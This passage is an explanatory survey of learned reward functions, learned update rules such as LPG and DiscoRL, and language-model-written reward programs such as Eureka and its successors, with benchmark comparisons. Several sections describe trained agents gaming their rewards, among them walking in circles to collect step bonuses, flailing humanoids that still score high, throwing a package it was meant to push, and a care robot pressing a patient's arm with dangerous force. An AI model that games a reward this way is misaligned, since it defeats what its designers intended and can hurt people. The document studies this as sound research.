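The memory also makes the reward harder to check than a hand-designed one. Someone inspecting the teacher in Non-stationary ABC would see it penalize the learner for going to the best object, and would have to know the swapping schedule to understand why.

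### What to aim for and how to act

Zheng and colleagues compared their teacher with two methods that put experience from earlier tasks directly into a policy. MAML learns starting parameters from which a policy can adapt to a new task in a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy over whole lifetimes, so that it learns to adapt through its memory.

When nothing changed between training and testing, RL² did better than the learned reward. The two policy methods, RL² and MAML, performed well from the first episode because their agents had already learned to walk around the room. A learner using the teacher's reward had to learn this for itself, but it eventually overtook MAML and performed about as well as RL².

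The order changed when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down in the learner's controls in Random ABC. Both transferred policies did poorly, because they had learned which moves to make. New learners with the teacher's reward still learned the task, because the teacher rewards changes in the learner's position, not particular actions. The reward also worked for learners with four additional diagonal moves, and for learners that used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. The transferred policies could not be tried in these two tests, because they have no outputs for the new moves and come with their own way of adapting.

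Zheng and colleagues say that a reward captures "what" to strive for, while a policy captures "how" to behave. The advice "try A, then C, then keep to the better one" is good whatever the controls are, but a learner still has to work out how to follow it. A reward is therefore a good way to store experience for learners that differ from one another, while a policy is better for learners that are all the same.

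These tests changed the learner but kept the room and the range of rewards, so they provide little evidence about whether a reward works for a different kind of task. Pappalardo and colleagues saw success drop on new kinds of robot-arm task even after their teacher had trained on ten kinds, though the teacher still helped new learners improve.

### From learned rewards to learned update rules

Pappalardo and colleagues also tried a teacher that supplies the advantage directly, so that the learner no longer has to calculate it from rewards. This worked slightly better, though the improvement was statistically significant on only some of the tasks. A teacher can take over even more of the learning algorithm. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a network called LPG (Learned Policy Gradient) to produce the learner's entire update:

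Δθ ∝ π̂ ∇ log π(a|s) − α ∇D(y(s) ‖ ŷ)

The number π̂ replaces the advantage. The learner also outputs a list of 30 numbers, y(s), for each state. The second term moves y(s) towards a target ŷ, where D measures the distance between them and α sets the strength of this term. The numbers in y have no predefined meaning. The network's inputs are the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. Because the inputs don't include the state or the action itself, the same network can train learners in completely different environments.

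A meta-gradient trains the network to maximize the learner's task return. Learners update every 20 steps, but episodes can last up to 2,000, so most of an action's consequences fall outside the network's input at any one time. The network can account for them only by making y carry information about later rewards. It learned to do this, and the researchers could recover a state's expected return from y almost as accurately as from a standard value estimate. A version with a hand-designed value estimate in place of y did much worse.

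LPG was trained on 15 toy environments, all grid worlds or short chains of choices. On most of these it did better than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm. It also trained learners to superhuman scores on 14 Atari games, which were unlike anything in its training. It did worse than A2C on Atari overall. Transfer improved as the researchers added more toy environments.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled this approach up in DiscoRL, a system described in *Nature*. Its network takes the learner's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and produces target probabilities for the actions and target values for the predictions. The learner moves its outputs towards these targets. Hundreds of learners train in parallel, each in its own environment, and the meta-gradient changes the shared network so that the learners perform better.

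The first version, Disco57, was trained on the 57 games of the Atari benchmark. According to the summary in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), it surpassed existing update rules on Atari. This test used new learners but the same games the rule was trained on. A stronger test of transfer used ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, neither of which Disco57 had trained on. The researchers then added these environments to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, the researchers report that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them, and that it improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

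DiscoRL replaces the learning algorithm, but someone still has to write the reward. It uses the environment's reward both as an input to the network and as its outer objective.

### Which way of training the rule works best?

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several ways to obtain a learned update rule. They tested these methods on LPG, on a learned replacement for one term in a standard algorithm, and on learned optimisers, which turn gradients into parameter changes. None of these components is a reward function, so the results apply to learned rewards only by analogy.

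| Method | Extra experience needed | Can a person read the result? | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network by evolution or meta-gradients | A lot | No | The only practical choice for rules with many inputs |
| Training a second network of the same size to copy the first | None | No | Often a small gain in new environments, but not for rules with a long memory |
| Fitting a formula to the network | None | Partly | Rarely an improvement, and a failure with more than a few inputs |
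| Asking a language model to propose code | Little | Yes | Strong transfer for simple rules |

For the single-term replacement, the language model's code performed worst of the options in the training environments but best in new ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to the code's similarity to the hand-designed algorithm that the search started from. Needing a good starting algorithm is also a weakness of the method, and they could not find a suitable one for LPG. The language model's code also relied on settings that the researchers tuned separately for each test environment.

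When the learned optimiser had many inputs, the language model failed to use them and often wrote code that produced errors. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, so a current one might do better. They also trained each rule only once because of the cost, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### How far does the evidence reach?

The evidence for transfer of a learned reward comes from small rooms and short runs with a simulated arm, while the evidence across dozens of games concerns update rules. This difference in scale partly reflects how much experience the researchers used for training. According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, Disco57 needed about 600 million environment steps per Atari game, or 34 billion in total. Multiplying out the settings of Zheng and colleagues gives about 256 million steps to learn the reward for the 5-by-5 room in Random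 ABC, almost half as many as for one Atari game.

Gaspard tested whether a teacher could learn from experience that takes less compute to generate. GREMLIN trains a DiscoRL-style teacher for a total of 225 million steps on 16 games whose rules and rewards come from random neural networks. New learners did better with the trained teacher than with an untrained one on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. But on each of those six, their average score was lower than that of learners using DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015. The results were also erratic. On Space Invaders, three of the five learners scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297, but the other two scored 19 and 34, worse than with the untrained teacher.

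The same experiment included Disco103, which beat DQN on only two of the six games:

| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's learners were small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million steps instead of 200 million, so this does not contradict the *Nature* results. It suggests that an update rule's advantage depends on being used in conditions like those in which it was learned, even on games that were part of its training.

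DiscoRL's network also keeps a memory of the learner's past updates. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested what this memory does. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling object, Disco103 learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, Disco103 failed with multipliers below 1. The memory apparently lets the rule adjust to the size of the rewards, which would otherwise have to be done by hand.

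Luo also found that when the controls in Catch were suddenly reversed, Disco103 recovered faster than DQN only because DQN was learning from a larger store of old experience, most of it from before the reversal. With stores of equal size, DQN recovered slightly faster.

A learner's environment can also change because other learners share it, and DiscoRL's training never included this. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) paired Disco103 with teammates that were also learning, and compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with and 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation task, a team with Disco103 improved by 1.07 points, but the partner had learned to make up for a Disco103 learner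 that had become worse. When Luo and Li put the trained Disco103 learner back with its partner's untrained policy, the pair scored 0.12 points lower than at the start.

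## How does a language model write a reward function?

Zheng and colleagues had to train new learners on their reward network to find out what it had learned. If the reward is a program, a person can read it directly. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model writes such programs and revises them based on how learners trained on them perform. Later systems use the same loop with some changes.

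### The Eureka loop

The language model, GPT-4 in most of the experiments, receives a short task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the observations. This code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the position of each fingertip or the speed at which an object is turning. The prompt also includes general advice on writing rewards and an instruction to use only inputs that the simulator already provides.

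A search then goes through these steps:

1. The model writes 16 reward programs independently. Each returns the total reward and the value of every component in it.
2. A separate learner trains on each program that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function written by a person scores each learner, and the program with the best learner goes through to the next round.
4. A script summarises that learner's training. It lists the fitness score and the value of each reward component at regular intervals.
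5. The model receives the winning program and this summary, and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, the search returns the program with the highest score from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, generating up to 400 programs for each task.

Writing 16 programs at a time protects the search against faulty code. In every environment tested, at least one of the first 16 programs ran. Revision also helps, since writing 16 programs and then 16 revisions produced better rewards than writing 32 first attempts.

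The prompt explains how to use the training summary. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a component barely changes during training, the learner cannot optimise it in its current form, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should scale it down. In one search for a reward to make a humanoid run, the speed component was the exponential of the humanoid's speed. It had grown to 204 by the end of training, while the posture component stayed at about 3.3. The model divided the speed by 5 inside the exponential, which reduces the reward for the same speed to about 3.

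### How one reward changed

In the object-rotation task, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The fitness function counts consecutive successes. The best program from the first round of one search had a single component:

r = exp(−20d)

Here d measures the mismatch between the two orientations. It is 0 when they match and 0.5 when they are half a turn apart. An object 30 degrees off earns about 0.71, and one 90 degrees off earns about 0.05. The fitness score was 9.29.

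The summary showed that this component levelled off early, while the fitness score kept rising. The model kept the component and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The score rose to 10.43. When the object's angular speed ω is above 5, the new program subtracts

exp(−10(ω − 5))

The model described this as a penalty for large angular velocities, but the penalty shrinks as speed rises above the threshold. It is almost 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6. A learner slightly above the threshold could avoid the penalty by spinning the object faster. The higher score does not show that the penalty worked as described, and it may be due to chance because each program was tested in only one training run.

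Ma and colleagues show further edits to a reward for the same task. One changes the 20 in the exponential to 30, so the reward falls more steeply away from the target. Another corrects a component that rewarded distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which would encourage the hand to stay away. The new version uses exp(−10 × distance), which is highest when the fingertip touches the object. The final program weights rotation at 0.5, closeness at 0.3 and the speed penalty at −0.2.

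### What is learned and what is given

The language model's weights do not change during the search. The model can improve on an earlier program only because the prompt contains that program and its training summary, and nothing carries over to the next task. Systems trained by meta-gradient instead accumulate experience in the teacher's parameters.

The outer objective is the fitness function, which a person still has to write for each task. For the humanoid, it measures forward progress per step. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, it checks whether the door has moved past a set point. Learners do not train on this score, but the search uses it to choose which reward program to keep. If the fitness function leaves out something the designer wants, the search does not select for rewards that include it.

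Like the evolutionary methods described earlier, Eureka needs a training run for every candidate. Its advantage is that the language model has already learned what useful rewards tend to look like. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 settings of just four numbers, whereas one Eureka search tries at most 80 programs for robots with dozens of state variables. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, using a simulator built for fast parallel training.

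Testing several programs is worthwhile because a model's first attempts vary so much. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examined this variation on an 8-by-8 version of the key-and-door task. The researchers trained five learners on each of five programs written by the same language model. Differences between the programs accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, though the estimate is rough because there were so few programs.

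### Why one score cannot tell failures apart

A success rate reduces everything a learner does to one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. A robot that never reaches a kettle and one that picks it up but always drops it before pouring both have a success rate of zero, but the first needs a reward for approaching the kettle and the second needs a better reward for holding it.

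The component values in Eureka's summary help with this. When Ma and colleagues removed them and left only the fitness score, average performance fell by 28.6% on one set of tasks. But the summary covers only what the program already measures, so if the reward has no term for hand contact, the summary contains no information about it.

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic summary with comments from a person who watched the humanoid. The first learner moved forward in squat jumps. After the model revised the reward function, the second learner alternated its legs but kept its torso low and walked like a duck. The third hopped on one foot. All three moved forward, so a measure of forward progress could not have shown what was wrong with each gait. The model then added terms to discourage hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back.

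### Watching the learner

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to watch the learner. The model first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes reward programs with components for them. After training, it reviews images from several episodes alongside the component values, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score in writing. The program with the highest average score is kept for the next round, and the model uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code.

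This also changes the outer objective, which is used to choose among candidate reward functions. Eureka uses a human-written function, whereas this method uses the vision-language model's scores. The person supplies an instruction in ordinary language, but the model also receives the simulator's test for success.

In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. One learner leaned its torso against the box and pushed it that way. The vision-language model gave the subtask about placing both hands on the box a score of 0.5, because the hand contact was weak. It then rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by

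min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If one hand touches the box fully and the other not at all, the average contact is 0.5 but the minimum is 0. Using the minimum therefore gives the learner no reward for moving the box unless it uses both hands.

On this task the learner reached full success early in the search, when its behaviour scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. Later revisions raised that score to 0.68. GPT-4.1, also a vision-language model, gave these scores, so it could miss the same mistakes as the GPT-5 model that guided the search.

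Lee and colleagues also added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time and tested each addition on the package task and a task of plugging in a charger. Adding visual analysis of the learner raised the average instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83. Dividing the task into subtasks then raised the success rate to 1.0 but hardly changed the instruction-following score.

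Subtask rewards can also conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the learner from trying to throw it.

### Searching beyond the latest winner

Eureka's prompt contains only the best program from the previous round. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if one round does worse than the round before, the next round builds on the worse program. Eureka still returns the best program it found, but it may have stopped trying to improve that program.

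Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, avoid this by keeping every program in a tree, where each revision branches off from the program it revises. To decide which branch to extend, the system starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ[√(2 log(N_parent + 1)/N) + v]

Q reflects the fitness scores of a program and its descendants, and N counts how often the search has visited that branch. The square root favours branches the search has rarely tried. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the program is to produce an expert-level learner. This estimate helps early in a hard task, when Q cannot separate the programs because they all score close to zero.

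The weight λ shrinks during the search. Suppose one branch has a scaled Q of 1 and eight visits, another has a scaled Q of 0.6 and one visit, and both have the same v. Without v, their values at λ = 0.5 are about 1.38 and 1.67, so the search picks the less explored branch. At λ = 0.1 they are about 1.08 and 0.81, so it returns to the branch with the higher Q.

The system then asks the language model for one of five kinds of revision:

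- Change the structure of the reward, for example by adding a component.
- Change only the weights and other numbers.
- Borrow components from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree.
- Review the sequence of revisions that led to this program and continue from what worked.
- Write something structurally different from programs on other branches.

In one branch of a task where two hands turn a cup, the language model first added a reward for keeping the hands near the handles. It then borrowed from other programs to add a term that steadies the cup's rotation, and reviewed earlier revisions to add one that steadies the cup's movement through space.

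RF-Agent also has the model describe each program again once the code runs, because the code may no longer match the original plan. A step like this might have revealed the mistake in the object-rotation penalty if the model had read the formula correctly.

Chang and colleagues use a shared pool of the five best programs instead of a tree. The same language model receives three sets of instructions. As the "Explorer" it looks for new kinds of reward, as the "Guardian" it makes cautious corrections to the best program, and as the "Evolver" it combines two programs from the pool. After a first round without roles, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 programs and the other two roles write 2 each. The Explorer's share then falls to 8, 4 and finally 0, and the Guardian and Evolver split the rest equally.

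When the task was to turn an object with a robot hand, the Explorer's programs scored 4.9 on average, compared with 18.8 for the Guardian's and 17.7 for the Evolver's. The Explorer can still be useful, since its scores varied the most, and the Guardian's average should be high because it starts from the best program so far. The changing schedule did better than a fixed division of 5, 5 and 6 on all four tasks where Chang and colleagues compared them.

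Neither system removes the main cost. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs still has to train a learner for every reward program it tests.

### Naming the failure

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a smaller search that tells the language model what kind of mistake it has probably made. A learner trains for a trial run of 500 episodes, and simple rules check the result:

- If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the learner may be collecting bonuses without doing the task.
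- If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, the bonuses may be too weak.
- If success has stopped improving after more than 1,000 episodes, the learner may be stuck. This rule never applied in the standard 500-episode trials.

The model receives the warning along with its old program and revises the program up to three times. In one key-and-door experiment, the program gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned a full point whether or not they brought the learner closer to the goal. The learner walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The first rule is designed to catch this pattern.

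The researchers removed parts of the feedback to test how much the warnings contributed. KeyCorridor is another grid task, in which the agent has to find a key in one of the rooms along a corridor.

| Feedback to the language model | Key-and-door success | KeyCorridor success |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

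The general list produced much of the improvement. The further gain from specific warnings could have been due to chance. In a later test with three language models, the researchers included the same list and a full description of the available inputs in the first prompt. Revision then brought no statistically significant improvement on either task after correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing the best of three independent programs also worked well, with 92.3% success on the key-and-door task.

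The rules can also make a reward worse. Simulated running tasks have no test for success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while total reward was around 2,000. The first rule therefore gave a warning every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. Replacing the rule with a check on whether rewards were rising or falling stopped the false warnings but did not make revision reliably better than a single attempt.

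The methods differ widely in how many programs they train learners on and in how they choose among them:

| Method | Programs per search | What selects the program |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 80 | Human-written fitness function |
| Reward Design Agent | 20 or 40 | A vision-language model's subtask scores |
| RF-Agent | 80 or 512 | Human-written fitness function, with the model's forecasts guiding the search |
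| R²E | 80 | Human-written fitness function |
| Diagnostic refinement | Up to 4 | None: full training uses the latest version |

### What code can and cannot measure

A program written by a model takes as little compute to run as a hand-written reward, because the model does its work between training runs. This matters in Lee and colleagues' tabletop tasks, where each learner trained for 50 million steps with 2,048 copies of the simulation running at once. A person can also change a single line of the program, or give Eureka a hand-written reward to start from.

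But the program can use only the quantities available to it. In the package task, the Reward Design Agent's program estimated contact from the distance between the hands and the back of the box, so it needed both positions. Without them, the vision-language model could still have detected the problem in the images, but the reward code could not have measured it. Outside a simulator, exact positions and contact forces are often unavailable, so the program would need sensors or another model to estimate them, and any estimation errors would make the reward less accurate.

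The language model also needs an explanation of what the available information means. With only a brief description of the grid tasks, models sometimes mixed up the numbers that stand for actions or used inputs that did not exist. Every program the researchers evaluated passed their automatic checks for such errors when the description was complete.

More information does not always help, though. On KeyCorridor, removing the text descriptions of events raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 86.8% over five runs of each version. After reading the programs, the researchers suggested that the descriptions had led the model to write overly specific rules.

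Some goals have no matching variable even in a detailed simulator. When the person watching Eureka's humanoid asked for upright running, the model had to describe it in terms of torso height, leg positions and contact with the ground. One learner hopped on one foot after training on a reward with terms for all three.

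## Do model-written rewards beat human-written ones?

In 2023, the evidence seemed to favour model-written rewards. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka, which uses GPT-4 to write rewards, on 29 simulated robot tasks. They reported that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The tasks came from two benchmarks, which included rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks. GPT-4 had probably not memorised these rewards, because the benchmarks came out around or after its training cutoff.

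The 83% figure for Eureka appears to include ties. Ma and colleagues write that Eureka beat or roughly matched the human reward on all nine tasks in the Isaac benchmark and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks in the Dexterity benchmark. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%.

The 52% depends on how the score is normalised. For the Isaac tasks, the score is

(generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|

The normalised score is the generated reward's gain over the sparse reward, divided by the human reward's gain over it. Gains are measured on the results of training with each reward, and the sparse reward is the fitness function itself. If the sparse reward leads to a result of 10, the human one to 11 and the generated one to 13, the generated reward scores 3 and the human reward scores 1, although the generated reward's result is only 18% higher. A few tasks on which the human reward barely helped can therefore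 raise the average score a lot.

### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison was unfair to both Eureka and the human-written rewards. All learners for a task used the same algorithm with the same settings, which were tuned to make the human-written rewards work well. This put Eureka at a disadvantage, since a reward that works with one setting can fail with another, as Booth and colleagues found.

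But Eureka could try up to 400 reward programs per task, and it chose among them using the fitness function, which was also the measure used in the final comparison. The human side had one program per task, and it is unclear how many versions its designers had tried. Ma and colleagues trained five new learners on each final reward, so one lucky training run cannot explain the result, but Eureka's many attempts might.

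Eureka's search seems to have mattered more than GPT-4's skill at writing rewards. Its early reward programs did worse on average than the human-written rewards and overtook them only after revision. With the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most Isaac tasks.

Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the human-written reward. On every task where they tried this, the result was better than both the human-written reward and Eureka's own, even when the human-written one was poor. The human-written reward must have contained something useful that the search did not find by itself. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

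Newer studies still report the best of several searches. *MLREF* (2026), which uses the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, runs three complete searches on each of 17 tasks and keeps the best reward. Its budget of 81 training runs includes all three searches, and the competing methods get 80. The automated methods are therefore comparable with each other, but a human designer would need about 80 attempts to be compared on equal terms.

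### Reaching the goal and following the instruction

Lee and colleagues compared their Reward Design Agent with Eureka and with the rewards supplied by two benchmarks. Both automated methods used GPT-5 to write the code. The researchers measured success with the benchmarks' own tests. To measure how well learners followed the written instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate five videos of each learner, four times per video, on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to a score from 0 to 1.

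| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: instruction | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Human-written, sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On the 12 tabletop tasks, both automated methods beat the dense human rewards on both measures, with only 20 programs per search. Only the Reward Design Agent solved the hardest task, which was plugging in a charger.

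On the four humanoid tasks, the human-written rewards almost never led to success. The table uses values from the paper's chart. The paper's text gives higher values for these rewards, 0.08 for success and 0.25 for following the instruction, but the ranking is the same.

Eureka's learners succeeded more often than the Reward Design Agent's on these tasks but followed the instruction less well. In the package task, the humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package instead of pushing it. Throwing also gets the package to the goal, so a search that selects for success doesn't favor pushing. GPT-4.1 rated instruction-following on this task at 0.68 for the Reward Design Agent, 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward.

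The instruction scores are somewhat unfair to the human designers. The humanoid benchmark has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them from the official task definitions. The designers had never seen the wording that GPT-4.1 used to grade the behaviour.

More attempts helped here too. Averaged over the package and charger tasks, the Reward Design Agent's success rate was 0.20 when it wrote one program in each of its five rounds, 0.51 when it wrote two per round, and 1.0 when it wrote eight.

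### When shaping helps and when it hurts

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* compares model-written and hand-written rewards using much smaller searches. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote and revised the programs. The hand-written rewards also had tuned bonuses. The table shows success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | Refined code | Hand-written |
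|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The first three tasks require the agent to find a key and open a door, among other steps. Learners rarely succeed without shaping, and both kinds help. On DoorKey-8×8, the hand-written reward worked in every run, so a model could not improve on it. On KeyCorridor, the refined code did far better than the hand-written reward. Its results varied widely between runs, but the gap of 57.5 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

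In LavaGap, the agent has to get past lava. Learners succeeded in most episodes without shaping, and the model's first attempts lowered the success rate by 26 points. FourRooms only requires finding the goal, so there are no intermediate steps to reward. Learners did best there without shaping and worst with the hand-written reward, so shaping written by a person can hurt as much as shaping written by a model.

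Refining the programs took up to 1,500 extra episodes of trial runs, but extra training does not explain their success. With the same total of 4,500 episodes, learners without shaping reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor, while learners with first-attempt code reached 57.9% and 54.8%.

#### Reward flooding and other coding mistakes

One of the most damaging mistakes in the first attempts was reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step drown out the reward for finishing the task. This happened with the DoorKey-8×8 program that gave 0.02 for every forward step and led the learner to walk in circles. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, an endless series of such steps is worth

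0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

If finishing gives a reward of 1, a learner can earn more by walking until time runs out, because finishing ends the episode and stops the walking bonus. Turns and the time limit reduce the total but don't remove this incentive. A potential-based bonus would have avoided the problem, but the method didn't require the model to use one.

People make this mistake too, as in the case of the bicycle that circled its starting point. The model's other common mistake was misunderstanding the interface, which someone who knows the environment well is less likely to do. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have much effect, which was hard to distinguish from an ordinary training failure.

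A complete description of the interface prevented such misunderstandings but not every coding problem. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the researchers had to reject 29 intermediate revisions before they got valid code.

### Do stronger models change the result?

In a later test by the same researchers, three models received the full instructions from the start. The table compares each model's first program with its refined version, using the same ten random seeds as before.

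| Model | DoorKey-8×8: first attempt | DoorKey-8×8: refined | KeyCorridor: first attempt | KeyCorridor: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Without that correction, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. But the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four runs and left six unchanged. With only four changed runs, the researchers' test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, so the result would not have been significant even without the correction.

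These tests concern the value of revising rewards, not how model-written rewards compare with human-written ones. Opus 5's first attempts reached 84.2% on KeyCorridor, compared with 29.2% for the hand-written reward. On DoorKey-8×8, DeepSeek's first attempts almost matched the hand-written reward's perfect score. Eureka needed a search to beat human designers in 2023, but here a newer model with a good prompt could do well in one attempt. The evidence comes from two small grid tasks, and the hand-written KeyCorridor reward was evidently not strong.

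The advantage disappeared on two simulated tasks, one running and one hopping, that already had a dense human-written reward. On HalfCheetah, the running task, the average return was 1,864 with the original reward, 2,215 with the refined code and 2,287 with a new hand-written reward, but results varied so much between runs that these differences mean little. On Hopper, extra training helped more than a new reward. Learners that trained on the original reward for 1,600 episodes reached a return of 882, while those with the refined code reached 472 after a process that used the same number of episodes, including trial runs.

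#### Describing a movement in code

The more recent *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, to compare three ways of teaching 19 behaviours to four simulated robots. In the first, modelled on Eureka, GPT-6 Astra revised the reward code based on the learner's performance. In the second, it created a reference motion and trained the learner to imitate it. The third also started with a reference motion, but the model could revise both the motion and the reward based on the result.

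The 57 people who rated videos of the results gave the methods average scores of 2.10, 3.60 and 3.97, respectively. In a handstand task with a gorilla-shaped robot, the learner trained with reward code alone lifted its rear legs and then failed. The one trained with the third method folded its legs inward first and completed the handstand.

None of the three methods used a complete human-written reward, so the study does not compare human and model designers directly. It does suggest that a stronger model does not solve the problem of describing a style of movement in code. The two better methods gave the learner an example to follow and built their rewards from an existing set of motion-tracking terms.

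### Nine high scores, none of them natural

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined whether benchmark scores reflect what designers want. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and the Anthropic Fellows Program rebuilt several published methods in one framework and had Opus 5 write all the rewards. Two of these researchers then rated videos of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them.

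The videos showed 67 policies for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, the humanoid benchmark that Lee and colleagues also used. Nine of the policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the humanoids moved by flailing wildly. Two raters who know the research well are not a representative panel, but other people would probably agree with them, because 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for this benchmark were the lowest possible and they were highly confident in all 73.

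Human designers are partly at fault, because people wrote the benchmark reward on which these policies scored well. To show that this reward was easy to exploit, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies. Most of the automated methods also used the benchmark reward to choose among the programs that Opus 5 wrote, so the reward's flaws influenced the selection.

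A simulated care robot had a more dangerous version of the same problem. It scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Across all the benchmarks, the raters gave 75 videos high marks for completing the task, and only 11 of these also received low marks for naturalness. The raters' judgements of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on the simpler robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench. A higher score is therefore better evidence of a good reward on simple arm tasks than on humanoid ones.

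Replacing the benchmark score with a model's judgement might not help. For the highest-scoring policies, Opus 5's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, while the human raters' differed by about 0.23. This is a reason to be cautious about GPT-4.1's scores in the package task, although that experiment used a different model and graded a different quality.

The study did not rank human-written rewards against the automated methods, but it measured how similar the two kinds of reward were. On Meta-World, the distance between them was 0.2 to 0.3, where 0 means two rewards have the same best policies and random rewards score about 0.65. Revision did not bring the generated programs closer to the human reward, and closer programs did not produce better learners. Ma and colleagues had also found that Eureka's rewards could do better than human ones while correlating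 only weakly with them. A designer therefore can't judge a generated reward by its similarity to a human-written one.

### Counting compute and human time

Model-written rewards take computing time mainly because learners must be trained to test them. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 93 searches on HumanoidBench took about 2,200 hours on H200 graphics processors, or about 24 hours for a search with 40 training runs. Each run took about 35 minutes. A hand-written reward that works the first time needs only one run, though most designers also use trial and error.

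Writing the code takes few resources by comparison. The models used around 1.5 million tokens (word-pieces) per search, across about 1,500 searches on all the benchmarks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Eurekaverse, a system that writes training environments instead of rewards. A full run costs about $15 in model fees but occupies eight graphics processors for about 24 hours.

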